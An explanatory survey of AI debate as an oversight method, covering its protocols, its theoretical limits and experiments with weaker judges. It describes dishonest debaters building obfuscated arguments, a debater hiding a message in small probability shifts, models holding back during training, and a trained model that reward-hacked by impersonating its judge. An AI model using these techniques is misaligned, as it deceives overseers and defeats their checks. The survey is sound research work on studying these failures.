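Irving and colleagues call the last condition their central claim. They hope that, if it holds, training will lead debaters to argue for the truth.

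A much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, so the proposal uses two copies of the same model to keep their abilities equal. Developers could also let each copy see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute to the judge.

Two copies of the same AI can still have unequal chances if the speaking order matters. In the six-pixel game with a fixed lie, the honest debater won 87.4 per cent of the time when moving first and 90.4 per cent when moving second. Developers can have the debaters speak simultaneously or run each debate twice, once in each order. A large gap between the two orders may also mean that the debate's result is inaccurate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show in a simple model that if the order can shift the judge's final estimate by some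 amount, the debate's error can be at least half that amount.

Two copies of an AI also share gaps in their knowledge. Both may be able to tell that an argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Such obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for debaters with limited computing power.

### Will either debater argue for the truth?

Chen and colleagues find the assumption of a truthful debater particularly concerning. The 2018 game doesn't require a debater to defend the true side or to lie. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out, a well-trained debater will pick the position most likely to win. Some positions may be harder to defend whether or not they are true, perhaps because the arguments for them have more parts.

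*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a toy model in which two AI systems know which of two answers is true and commit to an answer one after the other. Each system's main goal is to have the judge choose its answer. If the systems disagree, they present evidence, and the judge adds it up, ignoring that the debaters selected it. If they agree, the judge credits one of them at random.

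Both systems give whichever answer is slightly easier to support, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to accept the other one, because a system that opened with the harder answer would lose to an opponent that gave the easier one. If the false answer is easier to support, both systems give it, so no debate takes place and the judge sees two experts agree.

Adding a third debater can make matters worse, because two that agree can present more evidence than the one that disagrees. A slight preference for misleading the judge is then enough to make all three give the false answer, even when the truth is easier to support.

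Newer protocols are designed to reward honesty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. This holds for every individual question, but only if the claim has a stable decomposition, meaning that small errors in its sub-claims rarely change the conclusion. The theory also assumes that the final human judgment is correct.

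### When the debaters play badly

The theorems describe perfect play, which training will not produce. In the debate about primes, Bob has to pick a wrong half about 20 times in a row. If only one half is wrong each time and Bob identifies it 95 per cent of the time, Bob will catch the lie in about 36 per cent of debates. With cross-examination, Bob makes only one such choice, but has to choose from the whole computation.

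Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to refute them. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can reduce this risk by having debaters practise against earlier versions of the model, as the first AlphaGo system did, though Irving and colleagues warn that this may not always work. They hope that nearly perfect debaters will make honest mistakes and not try to mislead the judge, but concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

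Buhl and colleagues suggest a way to detect debaters that avoid good strategies during training. Developers would keep one debater fixed and continue to train its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. The test is weaker if the opponent is holding back too.

### Lies that are hard to refute

Kovařík and Carey found three kinds of question on which truth can lose even when both sides play perfectly. In their model, debaters can only reveal individual facts, and the judge has patience for a limited number:

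- **One side has more to prove.** Suppose the question is whether all 20 clauses of a contract are acceptable, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater cannot show all 20, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.
- **The outcome stays uncertain until the end.** In the odd-or-even procedure, the judge learns nothing about the result until the last answer comes out.
- **One side can stall.** A debater can reveal a misleading fact in one turn that takes the opponent several turns to explain away.

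These debaters can't make general claims and be held to them, as debaters in the 2018 proposal can. In that proposal, Alice can claim that all 20 clauses are acceptable, and Bob then has to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such commitments are critical to whether debate works.

Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that the question can't be settled in the available turns. This could prevent some false verdicts, but debate would be useless if debaters could always win that way.

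Debate can also fail because of the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge may reject a true premise that both debaters accept. The proposal suggests using several judges, giving more weight to those who perform well in tests, or restricting debate to questions that people judge reliably.

The final point may also involve concepts the judge has never met. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference about "free functors", an idea from abstract algebra. A judge who does not know the term might still see whether the conclusion follows from premises that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they say only experiments can show whether people can judge such inferences well enough.

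### True verdicts with a hidden message

The 2018 game had no good way to handle computations with random steps. Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each one looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. The doubly efficient debate protocol of 2023 prevents this. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together decide the bit, so neither debater controls it. If Bob disputes a reported probability, the debate stops and the judge samples that step many times to see who is right.

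Alice can only estimate these probabilities, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves that a debater can use this tolerance to pass on information that nobody asked for. In its example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but favours evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the judge was not asked to consider the cause.

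In the mathematical version, Alice sends one of two messages by shifting every reported probability slightly up or slightly down. If the shift is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation implies. But the information the transcript carries about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the message.

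Small shifts add up over many steps. Suppose that every step should be a fair coin toss, and that Alice raises the probability of heads by one percentage point to send one message and lowers it by one point to send the other. After 100 tosses, the expected number of heads is 51 for the first message and 49 for the second, a difference too small to tell reliably from chance. After 10,000 tosses, the expected numbers are 5,100 and 4,900, and someone who knows that the coin should be fair can identify the message about 98 per cent of the time.

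The theorem guarantees Alice's chance of winning only for shifts below 1/2,400, and for even smaller ones if the computation is sensitive to errors. With shifts of that size, an equally clear message would take nearly six million steps. The theorem also measures what an observer could in principle extract from the transcript, but a human judge might not notice the pattern, let alone change their beliefs because of it.

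As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as the error in a single step. With a window of 10,000 steps, Bob can detect a steady shift 100 times smaller than he can from a single step. Under this rule, an honest Alice still wins at least 60 per cent of debates about true claims, while an Alice whose steady shift is large enough to detect wins fewer than 1 per cent. However, the judge has to check every step in the window when Bob challenges the average, so debate saves the judge less work than it was meant to.

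## What if the debaters' own compute is limited?

The 2018 theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited compute, and this can hurt the honest one more, because a false argument may take little work to construct and an enormous amount to refute.

In the debate about counting primes, for example, Bob can tell which half of Alice's false total is wrong only if he can count the primes in at least one half of the range himself. If the range is too large for that, Bob may have good reason to think Alice's total is wrong but still not know which half to dispute.

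### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed even though neither can feasibly find the flaw. Their simplest example uses the factors of a large number.

A calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not show that 91 is 7 × 13. Tests of this kind are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the assumption that finding the factors of such numbers takes far longer.

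Suppose the debate is about whether a 617-digit number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which one. He picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue this way for about 300 rounds. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of picking the interval that contains the factor in every round is about one in 10³⁰⁰. If he misses even once, the judge ends up checking a true claim, and Alice wins.

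Bob can tell the judge that one of the claims must be false even though he doesn't know which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Since the objection sounds the same in both cases, the judge will either reject correct arguments or accept obfuscated ones.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause trouble. An honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in the short proof behind the test would be easier to spot. Their experiments, in which people debated physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string, worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument that was hard to distinguish from an honest one for every question they had been studying.

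The honest arguments in these debates were long too. Two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 necessary steps and each is independently 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is about 55 per cent. These findings are qualitative. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often judges were fooled, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

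They also give a recipe for constructing such arguments. Suppose that Alice wants to defend the false claim that a contract lets a tenant leave early. She picks a related statement that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true, such as "clause 9 is valid", and makes two claims:

- clause 9 is valid
- if clause 9 is valid, the tenant can leave early

If clause 9 is valid, the "if" claim is false. If clause 9 is invalid, the claim that it is valid is false, and the "if" claim is logically true because its condition is not met. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and Alice does not need to know which. With a slightly more elaborate version of this trick, she can keep splitting every claim in two and still have only one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the false one.

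Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A person might break a question down into sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and nobody could tell this breakdown from a good one without working through all the sub-questions.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters run in polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time using random numbers. Much expert knowledge falls outside this class. A physicist, for example, may have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

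Some arguments can still be trusted when the debaters' compute is limited. A debater can search all of a short argument for flaws, and can find a flaw by random sampling if the argument fails only when it has many. Doubly-efficient debate depends on arguments short enough to write out, and two later protocols depend on arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

### Writing out the whole argument

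In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice has to be able to produce every step of an argument that people could check. Suppose that checking the argument is a computation with *T* steps that uses *S* bits of memory:

1. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the computation.
2. Bob says whether the error is in the first half or the second.
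3. They repeat this with the disputed half until only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person.

For a computation that takes a million steps and uses 1,000 bits of memory, the debate takes about 20 rounds, and the judge reads about 20,000 bits. In general, for *T* steps and *S* bits of memory, the debaters' time is O(*T* log *T*), meaning at most a constant multiple of *T* log *T*, and the judge's time is O(*S* log *T*). The number of human-judgment queries is constant. With cross-examination, the judge's time does not depend on *S*.

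Obfuscation does not work here because Bob can find any error by running the computation himself. An honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited compute. Both debaters have to do the full computation, though, even after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate when the system is in use, without a human judge, and to trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

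The main restriction is that *T* is the length of an argument people can check, and such an argument may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) accepts that human thought and AI reasoning are both computations, so turning one into the other should increase the number of steps by at most a polynomial factor. But even a polynomial factor can make the method useless. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and the full justification for it might be about as long as the data.

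Debaters can save compute by writing out only the disputed parts of an argument, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Suppose that Alice, an AI system, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and that justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that people can check. The full argument has a million steps. If Bob picks one of Alice's steps and she justifies only that one, she writes just 2,000. But Bob may know that one of her steps is wrong without knowing which. To be sure of catching the error, he would need the justification for every step, which brings the total back to a million.

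*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores letting Bob test Alice on a similar problem whose answer he knows. In the prime-number debate, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in various intervals. If she claimed to know and got it wrong, that would show she cannot answer such questions reliably. This works for factoring because anyone can multiply primes, but for some problems there is no feasible way to create a convincing example along with its answer. Alice could also say that she doesn't know.

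Doubly-efficient debate takes much more work when people's judgments vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a computation's sensitivity to this variation with a number, *K*. If the probability of each human answer shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most about *K* points. The number of human-judgment queries grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge samples a disputed human judgment about 20 million times even when *K* is 1. A tighter proof might reduce this number, but a constant number of queries can still be too many for people to answer.

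### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each possible combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice can then earn points by correctly saying whether one of those probabilities is too high or too low, and Bob loses the same number of points.

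For example, Alice claims that most of three trials show that a drug works. In fact, all three do, but Bob is dishonest and gives her claim a probability of only 40 per cent. With rewards scaled as the protocol requires for this example, the debate runs as follows:

1. The protocol makes a random draw that comes out "true" with Bob's probability of 40 per cent. Alice receives 4/9 of a point if it does, or 0.18 on average.
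2. Alice says that 40 per cent is too low, and names the three trials as her sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers about the trials, and the protocol draws one combination at random. The result is 1 if most trials in that combination support the drug and 0 if they don't. Alice receives two-thirds of the difference between the result and 0.4, and loses points if the result is 0.
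4. Alice picks one trial and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. A person judges the trial, and Alice receives the difference between that judgment and Bob's probability.

If Bob now admits that all three trials support the drug, the result in step 3 is always 1 and Alice gains 0.4. If he sticks to his lie, he has to give at least one trial a probability of 60 per cent or less. Alice picks that trial and gains 0.4 in step 4. Either way, she averages 0.58 points instead of the 0.44 she would have received if Bob had been honest throughout, so Bob loses points by lying.

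The rewards also discourage obfuscation. Suppose Alice claims a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten intervals small enough for the judge to check. Bob knows from the test that there is a factor, but not where it is. He gives her original claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one interval contains a factor, with each equally likely. Each of her sub-claims, that a particular interval contains no factor, therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low for some interval, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once. Her average gain is zero, so she would have done better to admit that the number has a factor.

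Bob had to know as much as Alice about where the factor was, though he did not have to find it. If she had reason to think that some intervals were more likely than others and he did not, she could profit by betting on those intervals. The proof therefore builds Bob's strategy out of calls to Alice's. His strategy starts with uniform guesses, looks for bets that would make her money, and corrects the guesses until no such bets are left.

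The main theorem has two parts, where *d* is the number of levels of sub-claims and ρ measures how far small errors in the sub-claims can change a conclusion:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy of limited size lets Bob keep her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

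A small error term in the soundness guarantee shrinks as Bob uses more compute. When the conditions for both parts hold, Alice maximises her reward by answering almost all questions correctly.

A July 2026 version of the paper corrected the main theorem's definition of stability. The definition now uses errors in the probability of each sub-claim on its own, rather than its probability given the answers to the others. In the prime-number example, if the number really were prime, a dishonest Bob could give each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, an error of only 10 points. But his probabilities would also imply that if nine intervals contain no factor, the tenth certainly does, an error of 100 points. Alice can bet only on the sub-claim she picks, so she can exploit only the smaller error.

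### How much more compute does the estimator need?

The paper's description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's is true only in a theoretical sense. With *q* sub-claims at each level and a question *n* bits long, Bob's strategy may need up to a constant times *q* · 2³*^q* · *n* · *d*²/η² calls to Alice's, where η is the error term. This avoids the explosive growth that a search for the flaw could require, but the numbers can still be enormous. With three sub-claims per level, three levels, ρ = 1.5 and a 1,000-bit question, guaranteeing that Alice is right at least 90 per cent of the time takes about 900 billion calls, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. With ten sub-claims per level and the same ρ, the figure is about seven million times larger.

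These are upper bounds, and a trained model might need far less. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers, which would take exponential compute to obtain, so developers would have to rely on training to find a good strategy. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems written before the correction, asks whether a protocol could work with debaters that use less compute.

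Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's. The paper recommends updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The guarantee covers her average accuracy over many questions, so a judge cannot rely on it for any particular question.

The requirement for stable arguments is probably a bigger restriction. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct, because the protocol has no way to distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. This protects the judge from false answers, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved, since Barnes and Christiano also wanted a way to accept long, correct arguments. A mathematical proof is unstable because it fails if any necessary step is wrong. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator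 debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

Many tasks mix the two kinds of claim. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a question before presenting several pieces of evidence, and a wrong interpretation could ruin everything that follows.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues handles the same stable arguments more simply. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one sub-claim to debate further.

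They measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity (ρ), a quantity from complexity theory. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

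Suppose Alice and the judge agree to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples. Each of the 66 can therefore have a weight of 1/17, which gives a total of about 3.9. For any large set of papers with two-thirds in support, ρ is about 4. When the conclusion is false, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false example, without knowing which papers are suspect.

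If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false example would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. An argument in which every step is necessary is equally sensitive to one error. Alice's ten intervals in the prime-number debate have a ρ of 10, so she would lose at once if the agreed limit were 4.

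This measure is closely related to robustness, the property that allows spot checks when there is only one prover. Two-thirds support survives errors in up to about a sixth of the answers, so a verifier that sampled from all 99 papers would find a false example about one time in six. Bob does better because he ignores the 33 papers that Alice does not count as support.

The savings grow with the number of levels. Suppose that assessing each paper depends on 99 sub-claims, and each of those depends on another 99. With three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, Bob's chance of reaching a false one in a single debate is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Catching a lie 99 per cent of the time then takes about 293 debates, each needing one human judgment. If Alice had only the barest majority at every level, Bob's chance would be 1 in 50³, or 1 in 125,000,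 and debate would save nothing.

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the same question, but Alice would have to answer all 970,299 claims and Bob would have to check her answers. In each run of the sensitivity-based protocol, Alice answers 99 sub-claims at each of the three levels, so she gives at most about 87,000 answers in 293 runs. The sensitivity-based protocol therefore uses more human judgment to save the debaters' compute.

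These figures leave out some work. An honest Alice must already have a quick way to answer every sub-claim, including those at the top, each of which rests on thousands of others. Someone must also confirm that each set of sub-claims settles the claim above it, which Li and colleagues assume people can do easily. The weights are easy to calculate for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule for combining 99 answers could have up to 2⁹⁹ combinations to consider.

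Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol has a known chance of catching a false answer even if Alice is honest everywhere else. Bob also no longer needs a strategy tailored to Alice's, which should make training more stable.

### A limit on what debate can achieve

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If ρ is at least some value at every level, Bob and the judge together need a number of human-judgment queries proportional to ρ*^d*. In the example with three levels and a ρ of 4, they need at least 63 queries to be right 99 per cent of the time. The protocol uses 293, less than five times this minimum.

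The case of 50 supporting papers out of 99 shows why there is a limit. Suppose all 50 support Alice's claim, and Bob and the judge check ten of them. Now suppose instead that one of the 50, chosen at random, does not support it, so her claim is false. Bob and the judge see the same evidence as before unless that paper is among the ten, which happens only a fifth of the time. The judge will therefore usually give the same verdict whether the claim is true or false. More discussion with Alice doesn't help, because she can say the same things in both cases.

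The limit applies to Bob's and the judge's queries combined. Doubly-efficient debate can still reduce the judge's queries to one, but only because Bob does the rest of the checking using his own knowledge of how people would answer. So when an argument is highly sensitive, either the judge or the honest debater has to do a lot of work.

To get around this limit, a protocol would have to use something about human judgment other than the answers to individual questions. The proof allows the answer about one paper to change while every other answer stays the same, but real judgments are less independent than that. Someone who objects to a statistical method in one paper will probably object to it in others. A protocol that used such patterns might need fewer queries, although nobody has yet shown how.

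Li and colleagues think it implausible that the polynomial methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to human judgment, but they hope weaker assumptions might be enough. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her compute.

### How weak can the honest debater be?

In all of these protocols, the judge can have far less compute than the debaters, but the honest debater usually cannot have much less than the dishonest one. In the original form of debate, a dishonest debater who uses little compute can force an honest one to use an infeasible amount. The newer protocols prevent this, but each still requires a lot from honest debaters.

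| Protocol | What honest debaters must be able to do | Human judgments needed | Arguments it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Locate any flaw, whatever the compute required | One final check | Any in PSPACE, with unlimited compute |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Carry out the full computation that people could check | A constant number, growing with *K*² if judgments vary | Those short enough to write out |
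| Prover-estimator debate | Alice: answer every sub-claim. Bob: match Alice's knowledge, with many calls to her strategy | One per debate, with about ρ*^d* debates for a useful training signal | Stable ones |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Alice: answer every sub-claim. Bob: understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims | One per debate, with a multiple of ρ*^d* debates | Stable ones |

This matters if a developer hopes to save money by having a small model criticise a large one. Prover-estimator debate gives no guarantee in that case, because Bob needs all of Alice's information about her sub-claims and more compute than she uses. In doubly-efficient debate, the small model could beat even a much stronger dishonest model, but only if it could carry out the whole computation and accurately predict what people would say at each step.

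The sensitivity-based protocol is the most promising option for a critic with few resources. Bob does not have to judge whether any sub-claim is true, so he can know much less than Alice about the subject. He still has to understand the structure of her argument, and the debate may have to run hundreds of times. The arguments must also be stable, and researchers do not yet know how often this holds for the tasks they most want to oversee.

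## How well do weaker judges do in experiments?

The proofs about debate assume near-perfect debaters and a judge who gets the final step right. Experiments test debate with actual models and people in these roles. Many use questions with two possible answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone and after consultancy. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one model, which usually has to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases.

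### Judges who cannot see the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges that had less information than the debaters but were otherwise about as capable. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, typically about 7,000 tokens long (around 5,000 words). Each debater defended one answer for three rounds, in at most 150 words a round, and could quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text.

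| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. People also had a good sense of when to trust their verdicts. They were at least 75 per cent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and got 94 per cent of those right.

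Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model pick the one most likely to win. This made the judge more accurate, whereas making consultants more persuasive had the opposite effect. This supports the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when the opponent can quote from the same story.

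The verified quotations may explain much of the benefit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a result from the same experiments in which judges did better when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

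### Judges who see everything but reason less well

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four different models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and three of the four judges were less capable than the debaters. The ninth task used questions with images.

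When the article was hidden, debate beat both baselines for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did even better when it could read the article. So an overseer who can get the missing information directly should do that before setting up a debate.

Debate also beat consultancy on the five tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but it rarely beat letting the judge answer alone. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

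The difference is partly due to how much the judge can do alone. A judge who has not read a story can do little better than guess about it, so almost any evidence helps, but a judge who can see a whole mathematics problem may be able to solve it without help.

Another possible reason is that a debater can give the judge missing information but not missing ability. A capable judge can use a verified quotation, but a judge that reasons poorly may be told where a flaw is and still not follow the explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. This judge was as capable as the debaters, so a weaker one might have even more trouble.

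In theory, debate avoids this problem by narrowing the dispute to one step that the judge can check. These experiments did not test that, because the judge read the whole exchange and then decided who was right.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for its own answer, as it might during training. Judges tended to accept a lone consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but rejected a few more of the right ones. That trade-off is probably good for training, since rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

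Newer models do better under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A less capable judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the model defended its solution without a critic.

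The judge's score, macro-F1, averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the critic added and the share of problems each model could solve alone.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
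| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the two pairs that did not benefit. Being better at solving problems was not enough to make a critic useful. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate was 13 percentage points higher than its judge's, but it was no better at spotting wrong solutions.

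This explanation is still a hypothesis because there are only five pairs, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. The first gain in the table also depends on the prompt's wording, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, and a single critique produced nearly all of the improvement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from three rounds over one. In the theory, however, each extra turn lets a judge settle harder questions. The tasks in these experiments may not need long debates, or models untrained in debate may not use the extra turns well.

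### People with strong prior beliefs

People judging a debate may also have mistaken beliefs, which more evidence does not always correct. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. Unlike the debaters, the participants had no access to reference sources. They judged every claim before and after the discussion.

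| Prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The abstract's gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. About half of the 15.2 points comes from consultancy lowering the judges' accuracy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant.

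When mainstream judges started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued against it, only 39.5 per cent of their final answers were right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges who lacked expertise chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

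Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve after consultancy. The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent is only a little better than guessing. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, or about 100 in each, so chance alone could move such a figure by up to ten points. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

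Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate had not covered. These people's accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers count this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the change was not statistically significant.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop may be due to chance. These models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. Adding more model judges did not help significantly. When panels of similar judges discussed the debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

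### Debaters trained against a weaker judge

In all of these experiments, researchers told the models to debate but did not train them on the judge's verdicts. Debate is intended as a training method, and training also gives a model many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

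Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers, and did not change during training. At first the judge could solve about as many problems as the trained model, but the trained model soon overtook it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. The model's reward was the share of "correct" votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes were "correct", the model received 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 as the critic.

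Without a critic, the model learned to cheat. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations became superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. This two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who don't know the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

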